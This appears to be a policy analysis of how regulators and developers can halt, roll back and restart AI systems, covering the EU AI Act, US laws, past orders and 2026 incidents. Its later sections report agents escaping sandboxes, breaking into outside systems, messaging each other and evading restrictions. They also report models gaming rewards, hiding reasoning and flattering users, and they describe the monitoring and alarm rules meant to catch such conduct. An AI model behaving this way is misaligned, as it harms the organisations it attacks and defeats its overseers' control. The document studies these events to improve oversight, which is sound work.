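| Article 20 | Developer | A high-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Using a high-risk system as instructed may create a risk | Without undue delay | December 2027 or August 2028 |
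| Article 73 | Developer reports, authority responds | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then 7 days | August 2026, with little effect until December 2027 |
| Article 79 | National authority | A system presents a risk and breaks the rules | At most 15 working days for the company to comply | August 2026 |
| Articles 75a–75c | AI Office | A system under its supervision breaks the rules | A "reasonable period" | August 2026 |
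| Article 93 | European Commission | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None | August 2026 |

If a developer puts a system on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Even new copies of the old design are exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption gives a developer a reason to avoid major changes to an old system, including changes that would make it safer.

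### Duties to stop without an order

Under *Article 20* of the EU's AI Act, a developer with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawing a system means ending its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling their copies. The developer chooses the appropriate action, so it may correct a fault without halting the system's supply or use.

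Article 26 is closer to NIST's stop-use principle. A deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under EU product law, a risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, a standard similar to NIST's "unacceptable". The hospital in the earlier example would not need proof that its triage tool had killed anyone before suspending it. However, Article 26 does not specify how to suspend a system safely or what the hospital must show before using it again.

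Neither duty depends on an official's order, so a company can appeal only if an authority penalises it for failing to act. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Article 73* requires developers to report serious incidents but not to halt the system. They must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. After a serious injury, 22 days could therefore pass before anyone had to stop the system. If the system had a 0.5% chance of seriously injuring someone each day, the chance of another serious injury in that time would be about 10%.

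The developer must also investigate the incident and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A developer that wants to roll back a faulty version quickly should first keep a copy of it and notify the authorities.

Lawmakers did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate duty already covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread across the EU from the most capable models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. This duty does not require a halt either.

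### Orders from national authorities

Each EU country has at least one market surveillance authority, which checks that products on sale follow EU rules. Under *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.

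If the company does not comply, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. If any of them objects, the Commission reviews the measure. The European Commission's *Article 81* requires every EU country to restrict the system if the Commission upholds the measure, and requires the first country to withdraw the measure if the Commission does not.

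The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it, except in urgent cases, and it can challenge the order under national law. These protections are reasonable because a regulator may be wrong, but in a country without a good emergency procedure, they could delay action for weeks, even against a system that does its damage within hours.

Under Article 79, an authority can act only if a system breaks the rules as well as posing a risk. Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* reproduces an exception that lets an authority act against a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it follows every rule.

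The postponement weakens Article 79 for now. An authority can act against a system that breaks a prohibition or transparency rule already in force, but it cannot yet use the Act's accuracy requirements to withdraw the triage tool. To do that, it would have to rely on medical device law or another existing law.

### The Commission's powers over chatbots and models

The Digital Omnibus moved oversight of many of the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. The office now has sole authority to enforce the Act against ChatGPT and most other systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

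Before ordering such a company to comply, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings. It then sets a reasonable deadline and can order a withdrawal or recall if necessary. It can fine a company that refuses, and add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum daily penalty would be about €2.7 million. If a fifth of that turnover came from the EU, the company's EU turnover would be about €11 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to keep the system running and pay. If nothing else would effectively remove a serious risk, the AI Office can also have internet companies restrict access, which would be harder for the company to ignore.

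A national authority that sees a chatbot causing harm can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. It can answer sooner, but a four-month deadline is poorly suited to harm that is already occurring.

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a developer follow the Act's rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A request to withdraw or recall a model need only meet the article's general condition that it be necessary and appropriate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as measures for the most extreme cases.

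The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Article 93 does not mention appeals, a deadline or conditions for restarting, but the developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice. The Commission may hold talks with the developer before making a request, and can make any safeguards the developer offers legally binding. That may be the best outcome when the fault is easy to fix, but the Act does not require the developer to halt the model during the talks.

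*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 11 September 2026 that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. So far the Commission appears to have requested information but not stopped any model. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems, the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more.

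Collecting evidence first is sensible, but the AI Office may struggle to judge it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office had 36 staff in its model evaluation unit when its new powers were about to begin.

### Stopping and disclosure in the United States

The clearest US duty to stop using AI applies to federal agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. If a high-impact system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it.

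The agency judges its own compliance. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The agency must report waivers to OMB, which gives someone outside the agency some chance to notice if it grants them too freely. A person harmed by a high-impact system should be able to appeal the decision in their own case, but the memo gives them no way to make the agency stop using the system. The memo also excludes national security systems, some of which could do the most harm.

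California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. It does not require them to halt a model, and no official can use it to order a model's withdrawal, even after a catastrophe. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the developer can contest in court.

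SB 53 could still make a developer's promise to halt enforceable, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework requires a halt and the developer doesn't comply, the attorney general can sue. But if the halt would cost $30 million, as in the earlier example, a single penalty of $1 million is a weak deterrent. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since it penalises a company for breaking a strict promise but not for never making one. A legal minimum for when to halt would remove the advantage of promising less.

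New York's legislature came closer to creating a power to stop AI systems when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The final version drops the ban and, like SB 53, is a disclosure law that gives regulators no power to order a halt. From January 2027 it will require safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does, and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

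A federal executive order of June 2026 covers voluntary government access to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Government testing could reveal a danger that the developer had missed. But developers have no duty to grant access, and an official who found a model dangerous would need some other power to stop it.

Congress is considering a stronger measure. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty is better suited to enforcing a halt than a single fine because the cost of refusing keeps rising. But even at the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would take 120 days to reach $30 million, the cost of the halt in the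 example.

### Four real orders

Regulators have stopped AI systems several times without using any of these AI laws. The table compares four cases.

| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Cruise in California, 2023 | Rite Aid in the US, 2023 | Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A data leak and suspected breaches of privacy law | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company's account was incomplete | Facial recognition falsely identified customers as shoplifters | Users made sexual images of real people without consent |
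| From harm to order | 10 days after the leak | 22 days | At least three years | About two weeks after the images began to spread widely |
| Scope | Use of personal data from people in Italy | Driverless cars in California | Facial recognition for surveillance, for five years | Access within each country |
| Terms of return | A published list of privacy measures | Proof of safety to the regulator's satisfaction | The end of the ban, then testing and monitoring | Added safeguards and continued supervision |
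| Outcome | Returned after 29 days | Driverless service never returned | The company closed its stores in 2025 | Returned after 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia |

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, before finishing its investigation, Italy's data protection authority used its emergency powers under privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data and had no way to keep young children out. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

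The authority published its conditions on 11 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and ask users' ages. The authority could easily check these changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had until September to introduce a full age-verification system, so the service resumed with part of the remedy only planned. This is how NIST's phrase "can be sufficiently managed" would work in practice. Accepting a plan was a reasonable compromise for a privacy problem, but it would be a poor one for a fault that could kill people.

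The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around the block also rose, which made the halt less effective.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a simpler power, because Cruise needed its permits to run driverless cars on public roads. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

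The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it a video ending before the dragging and had not mentioned what followed. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October and suspended the driverless permits on 24 October. Half of the 22-day delay therefore arose because the DMV lacked evidence that Cruise held. Requiring Cruise to hand over all recordings within a day would have been a better safeguard than trusting it to describe them.

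The suspension had no end date, but it still allowed tests with a human driver on board. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars across the country and updated the software on 950 vehicles. The update could not resolve the DMV's other concern, that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

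The Rite Aid order came very late. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that thousands of matches were wrong and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. Rite Aid had also failed to track how often the system made mistakes, so it could not have applied a stopping rule based on that rate.

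The FTC announced the ban in December 2023 as part of a settlement. By then Rite Aid had not used the system for about three years, so the ban could only prevent a repeat. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which its benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the cost-of-error formula, but proving it after the fact takes time. The order's lasting terms are a more useful model. Once the ban ended, they would have required Rite Aid to test any similar system and stop using it if the company could not control the risks to customers.

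In the Grok cases, the evidence was public. Around the turn of 2026, users of X were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines a few days later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent two notices to X and xAI and concluded that they were relying too heavily on users to report abuse. It lifted its block on 23 January after X added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February but warned that it could block Grok again.

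These governments acted quickly because the harm was public and internet companies could block the service without xAI's help. Blocking image generation alone would have harmed fewer legitimate users, but only xAI could do that. Blocking the whole service was a reasonable way to make xAI do it.

The EU has since added a prohibition aimed at the same abuse. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. The AI Office would enforce the ban for a system like Grok.

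### What an order cannot reach

An order cannot bring back model weights that people have already downloaded, so regulators should act against dangerous weights before they are published. After publication, a regulator can make the developer stop distributing the weights and can act against companies that host the model. But if 100,000 people have copies and 99% of them delete theirs, 1,000 working copies remain, and any owner can upload the model again. In the cost-of-error formula, the share of harm that an order averts may be high for accidents among ordinary users, most of whom rely on a hosted service, but close to zero for misuse by a determined criminal.

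Borders also limit a regulator's orders. People in Italy could reach ChatGPT by using a VPN to appear to be abroad. The AI Office can exclude an American developer from the European market, but it can enter a company's premises only in the EU, so it cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Texas.

The largest gap in these powers is use inside the developer's own premises. The EU's AI Act covers developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. After the summer's break-ins, which began during tests, legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes lawyers contesting the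 Act's reach, while the Commission insists that companies must follow it.

The Commission's case is stronger if the model in the test was already on sale in the EU, because its developer then has a continuing duty to manage systemic risk. The measures named in Article 93 are poorly suited to an unreleased model, since a developer cannot withdraw or recall something it has never supplied. The Commission might instead request safeguards during development, but it would first have to show that the Act applied to the model.

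American law leaves a similar gap. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but does not let the state stop that use. NIST's principle covers both development and deployment, while these legal powers mostly begin when a company offers its model to others. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, but regulators probably could not have used these AI laws to order the same pause.

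## Stopping safely and deciding when to restart

The people who run an AI system usually have to carry out a halt, whoever orders it. NIST says they should cease "in a safe manner". Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's list of recommended practices, adds that organisations should phase out systems without increasing risks, and that a system should be able to "fail safely". A safe halt ends the harm without doing comparable harm to people who rely on the system. Staff should therefore choose the narrowest action that ends the harm and have a substitute ready.

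### The range of halts

The table lists the main actions from narrowest to widest. The times are rough estimates for a system that the developer hosts.

| Action | Harm it ends | What keeps running | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a function | Harm done through that function, such as an agent's unwanted purchases | The rest of the product | Minutes to hours |
| Restrict users | Harm to or by the excluded group, if the company can identify its members | The full product for everyone else | Hours |
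| Roll back | Harm that arrived with the latest version | The older version, with its own faults | About a day for a large service |
| Withdraw the product | Harm through the developer's public service | Internal use, training and any copies of the weights held elsewhere | Hours, though some users may never return |
| Stop internal use | Harm from the developer's own use of the model | Public products and training | Hours to weeks, depending on what needs checking |
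| Stop training | Harm during training, such as an escape, and any further growth in the model's abilities | Every finished model | Hours from a saved copy, or weeks if the training environment needs rebuilding |

A wider action does not always include the narrower ones. Stopping training, for example, does nothing for someone whom the current chatbot is harming.

Disabling a function works only if the model cannot do the same thing another way. In 2026 OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After disabling a function, staff should check that the model can no longer use it, and be ready to stop the model altogether.

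Stopping internal use can also interrupt work that makes AI safer. When OpenAI was moving its research to more secure environments in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment work. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. Once they do, stopping every model at once might leave its networks poorly defended.

Halting training keeps a model from learning more bad behaviors but does not remove those it has already learned. To remove them, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a model called Mythos Preview showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic rolled the model back three days, changed the training tasks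 and resumed training. A developer that takes longer to notice a fault has to discard more work.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A quick, partial measure can reduce harm while staff prepare a slower one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, staff reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch might have destabilised the service.

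Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the results of automated tests and a small user trial looked good, none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It later blamed the problem partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

A rollback suited this fault because users lost little by returning to a version they had been using days earlier. But the older version might have had a milder form of the same fault, so OpenAI still needed a test for sycophancy.

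### The harm a halt can do

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched the model's successor, GPT-5. The withdrawal was part of that launch, not a safety halt. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others treated it as a companion and described grief at losing it. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI restored it within a week. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

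If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because it was dangerous, restoring it would have brought back the danger. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. The warmth that made people miss the model may also have made it riskier for vulnerable users. A company that halts such a model without preparing its users may be pressured into restoring it before fixing anything.

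OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By its count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Most people had therefore switched before they had to, although 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

A fallback reduces the harm further if it can handle the work. Suppose the hospital withdraws its triage tool at night and one nurse takes over. A nurse who needs four minutes per patient can sort 15 patients an hour. If 20 arrive each hour, the queue grows by five an hour, so the hospital needs a second nurse on call. Nurses who haven't sorted patients by hand for two years will also be slower than they used to be. NIST recommends considering workable alternatives that don't use AI, and the best time to do this is before the hospital depends on the tool.

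Harm continues during a notice period or phased withdrawal. Suppose a companion chatbot seriously harms two users a day, and withdrawing it overnight would send 30 others into a crisis. If the company instead phased it out steadily over two weeks, the chatbot would harm about 14 more users, but only ten might suffer a crisis, for a total of 24 instead of 30. If the chatbot harmed four users a day, it would harm about 28 during the phase-out, bringing the total to 38, so an immediate halt would be better.

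The company can often combine an immediate stop with a gradual one. It could end the chats at once for users whose conversations show signs of danger, offer them human support, and give everyone else time to adjust. Businesses that have built the model into their own software may also need notice, because an untested replacement could introduce new faults.

### Deciding in advance who can stop a system

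NIST's most direct guidance on preparation, Manage 2.4, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and for organisations to assign responsibility for doing so. In the hospital, superseding the tool could mean returning to last month's version, disengaging it could mean letting it run without affecting the queue, and deactivating it would mean switching it off.

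Manage 2.4 covers systems that have already shown a problem. An organisation should make the same arrangements for a model that poses a catastrophic risk, even if the model has worked as intended so far.

NIST makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, but an executive may be unavailable when an alarm goes off. Executives should therefore approve the stop rule in advance and let a named person on duty apply it without asking permission. Restarting the system should require approval from more than one person. The organisation should also promise not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith, because staff who fear punishment will wait until they are certain, which is usually too late.

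Lawmakers disagree about whether the person who can order a shutdown should work for the company. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes a bill that would let the US homeland security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, and another that would leave that decision to companies. An outside official is useful when a company has a strong reason to keep the system running. But the company's staff would still have to find every running copy, and large models run across data centres built to keep working when one part fails.

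### The 30-minute rule

Staff also need a default action for when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI described one in August 2026 for the training and testing of its most capable models. If the company's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

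Without the rule, staff might wrongly let a run continue until someone proved that the alarm was real. Suppose a pause costs $200,000 in idle computers. An escaped agent would do $50 million of damage, and the pause would prevent 80% of that, or $40 million. By the cost-of-error formula, staff should pause if the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. Few people could rule out a chance that small in half an hour, so most unexplained alarms should lead to a pause.

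Half an hour is still a long time for a fast agent. OpenAI separately aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring software flagging a concern, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. Anthropic uses a stricter default in its own tests. When its software detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This default works better for tests, where a needless stop wastes little, but cutting off a system that patients or customers depend on could itself be dangerous.

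On 20 September, a month after OpenAI described its rule, one of its agents reached the public internet from a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Stan reports that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

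Acknowledging an alarm is not enough. A safer design would stop the run after 30 minutes unless a named person cancelled the stop and recorded why. OpenAI's published rule gives the decision to three teams, so each could easily assume that another is handling it.

The failure of the automatic stop is also a good reason to rehearse. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30 successful rehearsals in a row to be 95% confident that its stop fails less than 10% of the time. Monthly rehearsals would take two and a half years to reach that number, so the company should test the mechanism far more often on small training runs. An occasional unannounced rehearsal on a large run would also test whether the staff on duty are willing to use the stop.

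Too many false alarms can weaken any rule for stopping an AI system. Anthropic found that people reviewing its training tasks had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Companies should also have a second reviewer recheck a sample of dismissed warnings.

### What should happen before a restart

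Five conditions make a restart reasonably safe:

- Staff have identified the cause.
- The repaired system has passed tests based on the original failure.
- Someone has assessed the residual risk again.
- A person outside the project team has approved the restart.
- Use will return in stages, with a threshold for stopping again.

OpenAI met several of these conditions when it restored internal access to its long-running model. It found that the model became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added software that monitors the whole task, since a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something nobody would have approved.

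Staff then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI concedes that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, so one replay without a fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If a fault appears in 20% of replays, there is about a 33% chance that it won't appear in any of five replays. It takes 14 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

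An assessment of the residual risk should consider what the missed actions could have done. One was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end in its computing environment if it hadn't timed out. "Low severity" may be a fair description because the damage would probably have been contained, but the time-out was luck and should not be counted as a safeguard.

A system that passes tests based on the old failure may still fail in a new way. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face breach, but the agent in September escaped by a different route. Kahn (2026) reasonably concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier improvements were insufficient. A restart test should therefore include red-teaming, in which people or other models look for new ways to break the safeguards. If staff cannot find or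 remove the cause, they may have to abandon the model. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September.

The person who approves the restart should have no stake in the project's deadline. For regular risk assessments, NIST recommends independent assessors or internal experts who did not directly develop the system, and the same standard would suit restarts. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, regulators from several countries tested the new procedures. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself that its long-running model was ready for limited use. That may be acceptable for a small internal trial, but much less so for a model that could harm the public.

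A staged return limits the damage if the assessment is wrong. OpenAI restored only limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. Each stage should end after a set amount of use rather than on a set date, because a month without incidents is weak evidence of safety if hardly anyone used the model. Stages can also be based on the level of risk. After pausing its riskier training environments in the summer of 2026, Anthropic restarted most reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments closed until people could review them individually.

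### Anthropic's exit criteria

Anthropic has also made staff meet conditions before returning to their normal work. In April 2026, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It paused work on most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers, along with some researchers who had been training models, to security, reliability and privacy. It set "strict exit criteria" for each team, and most teams had met them by early summer.

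This approach has two advantages over setting a return date. Each team goes back when its work is done, whether that is early or late. The company also has a strong incentive to finish the work, because new features have to wait. However, that incentive could lead managers to accept poor work, so another team should check the results. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

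The criteria also could not cover dangers that nobody had considered. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside organisations. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. A team can meet every condition on its list and still leave a serious gap, which is another reason to have outsiders review it.

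### When a halt becomes a delay

A halt mostly postpones harm if nothing changes while the system is off. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each month. Over a year, the chance of a disaster is about 46%. A two-month halt with no repair lowers this to about 40%, because the system runs for 10 months instead of 12. If the company uses those two months to cut the monthly risk to 0.5%, the chance for the year falls to about 5%.

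Vague restart conditions make the first outcome more likely, because a company can meet them without lowering the risk. The table compares three vague phrases with stricter alternatives. The figures in the alternatives are invented.

| Condition | How someone could meet it without lowering the risk | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "More evidence of alignment" (OpenAI, August 2026) | Run one more test with a good result | No serious unauthorised action in 3,000 realistic test runs |
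| "Hardened our systems further" (OpenAI researcher, September 2026) | Make any small improvement | Every sandbox blocks all outside connections in daily tests |
| "Performed additional red-teaming" (OpenAI, September 2026) | Carry out the tests, even if the testers break through | Outside testers fail to break through in 500 hours |

OpenAI's condition for the September restart was stronger than the third row alone, because the company also had to confirm that it had closed the gap. It may also have used stricter standards internally. When it resumed training in October, it had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That change is specific enough for an outside inspector to check.

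Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar distinction in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, slowing down means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. A company can still announce an expected restart date to help users and staff plan, as long as it postpones the restart if the system fails its tests.

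Strict restart conditions can also turn out to be wrong. If the company learns that a test is flawed, or that a safer repair makes the test unnecessary, it should be able to change the condition. But the person who approves the restart should also have to approve the change, and the company should publish the old and new wording before the system runs again.

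## Judging the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Several times in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each halted some of their training, testing or releases. No regulator appears to have ordered any of these halts, so the companies decided for themselves when to stop and what to fix before resuming.

### Anthropic's halts in the spring

Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview in February after seeing signs that the model was cheating for rewards. Anthropic says the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, and because Anthropic acted this early, it lost only three days of work. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic noticed a tendency to cheat only late in training.

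By April, Anthropic staff were creating training environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises) faster than they could check them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. It froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. Staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments, and repaired environments had to pass a new review before staff could use them again.

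Anthropic later tested the effects of such faults by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked other organisations' systems to complete its tasks, while models without the extra training behaved much better. The experiment supports the decision to stop and repair the environments. It doesn't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because all 80 environments were faulty, a far higher share than in Anthropic's normal training. Some faulty environments got through the new review, and Anthropic suspects they contributed to the incidents it discovered in July.

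Anthropic also limited the release of Mythos to selected companies, because a model that can find serious flaws in software can also exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). This was a restriction, not a halt. It kept the model away from most criminals while partners such as Apple used it, but it did not make Anthropic's own tests safer.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had warning signs almost eight weeks before it stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of these signs.

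That problem began on 4 July, when heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents regained internet access the same day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The crash caused an unplanned halt, which OpenAI ended without identifying what had caused the crash. Staff treated it as an ordinary security fault, but the underlying problem was the agents' behavior. If OpenAI had asked the team that saw the signs in May to approve the restart, it might have prevented the breach.

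Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests that day. They linked the breach to the agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It already had similar monitoring for many of its training runs and for most internal use of coding agents, but not for these tests. OpenAI acted on the day of the alarm, so the delay after the break-in was mainly due to failing to detect it sooner.

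NIST's wording does not cover harm that is already occurring but is not severe, and the breach is a real case of this. The agents took only limited private data, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI was still right to stop the tests, because the agents could have done more damage at any time.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding signs of trouble. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It began notifying them on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

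Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Anthropic acted quickly once it looked for incidents, but it started looking late. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and in August the company found a fourth, from January. Before July, it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the tests ran. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. A review of a random 5% of the runs would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six.

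Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both sets of tests and most of the training. It had added stronger isolation and software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to commit to new practices, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed.

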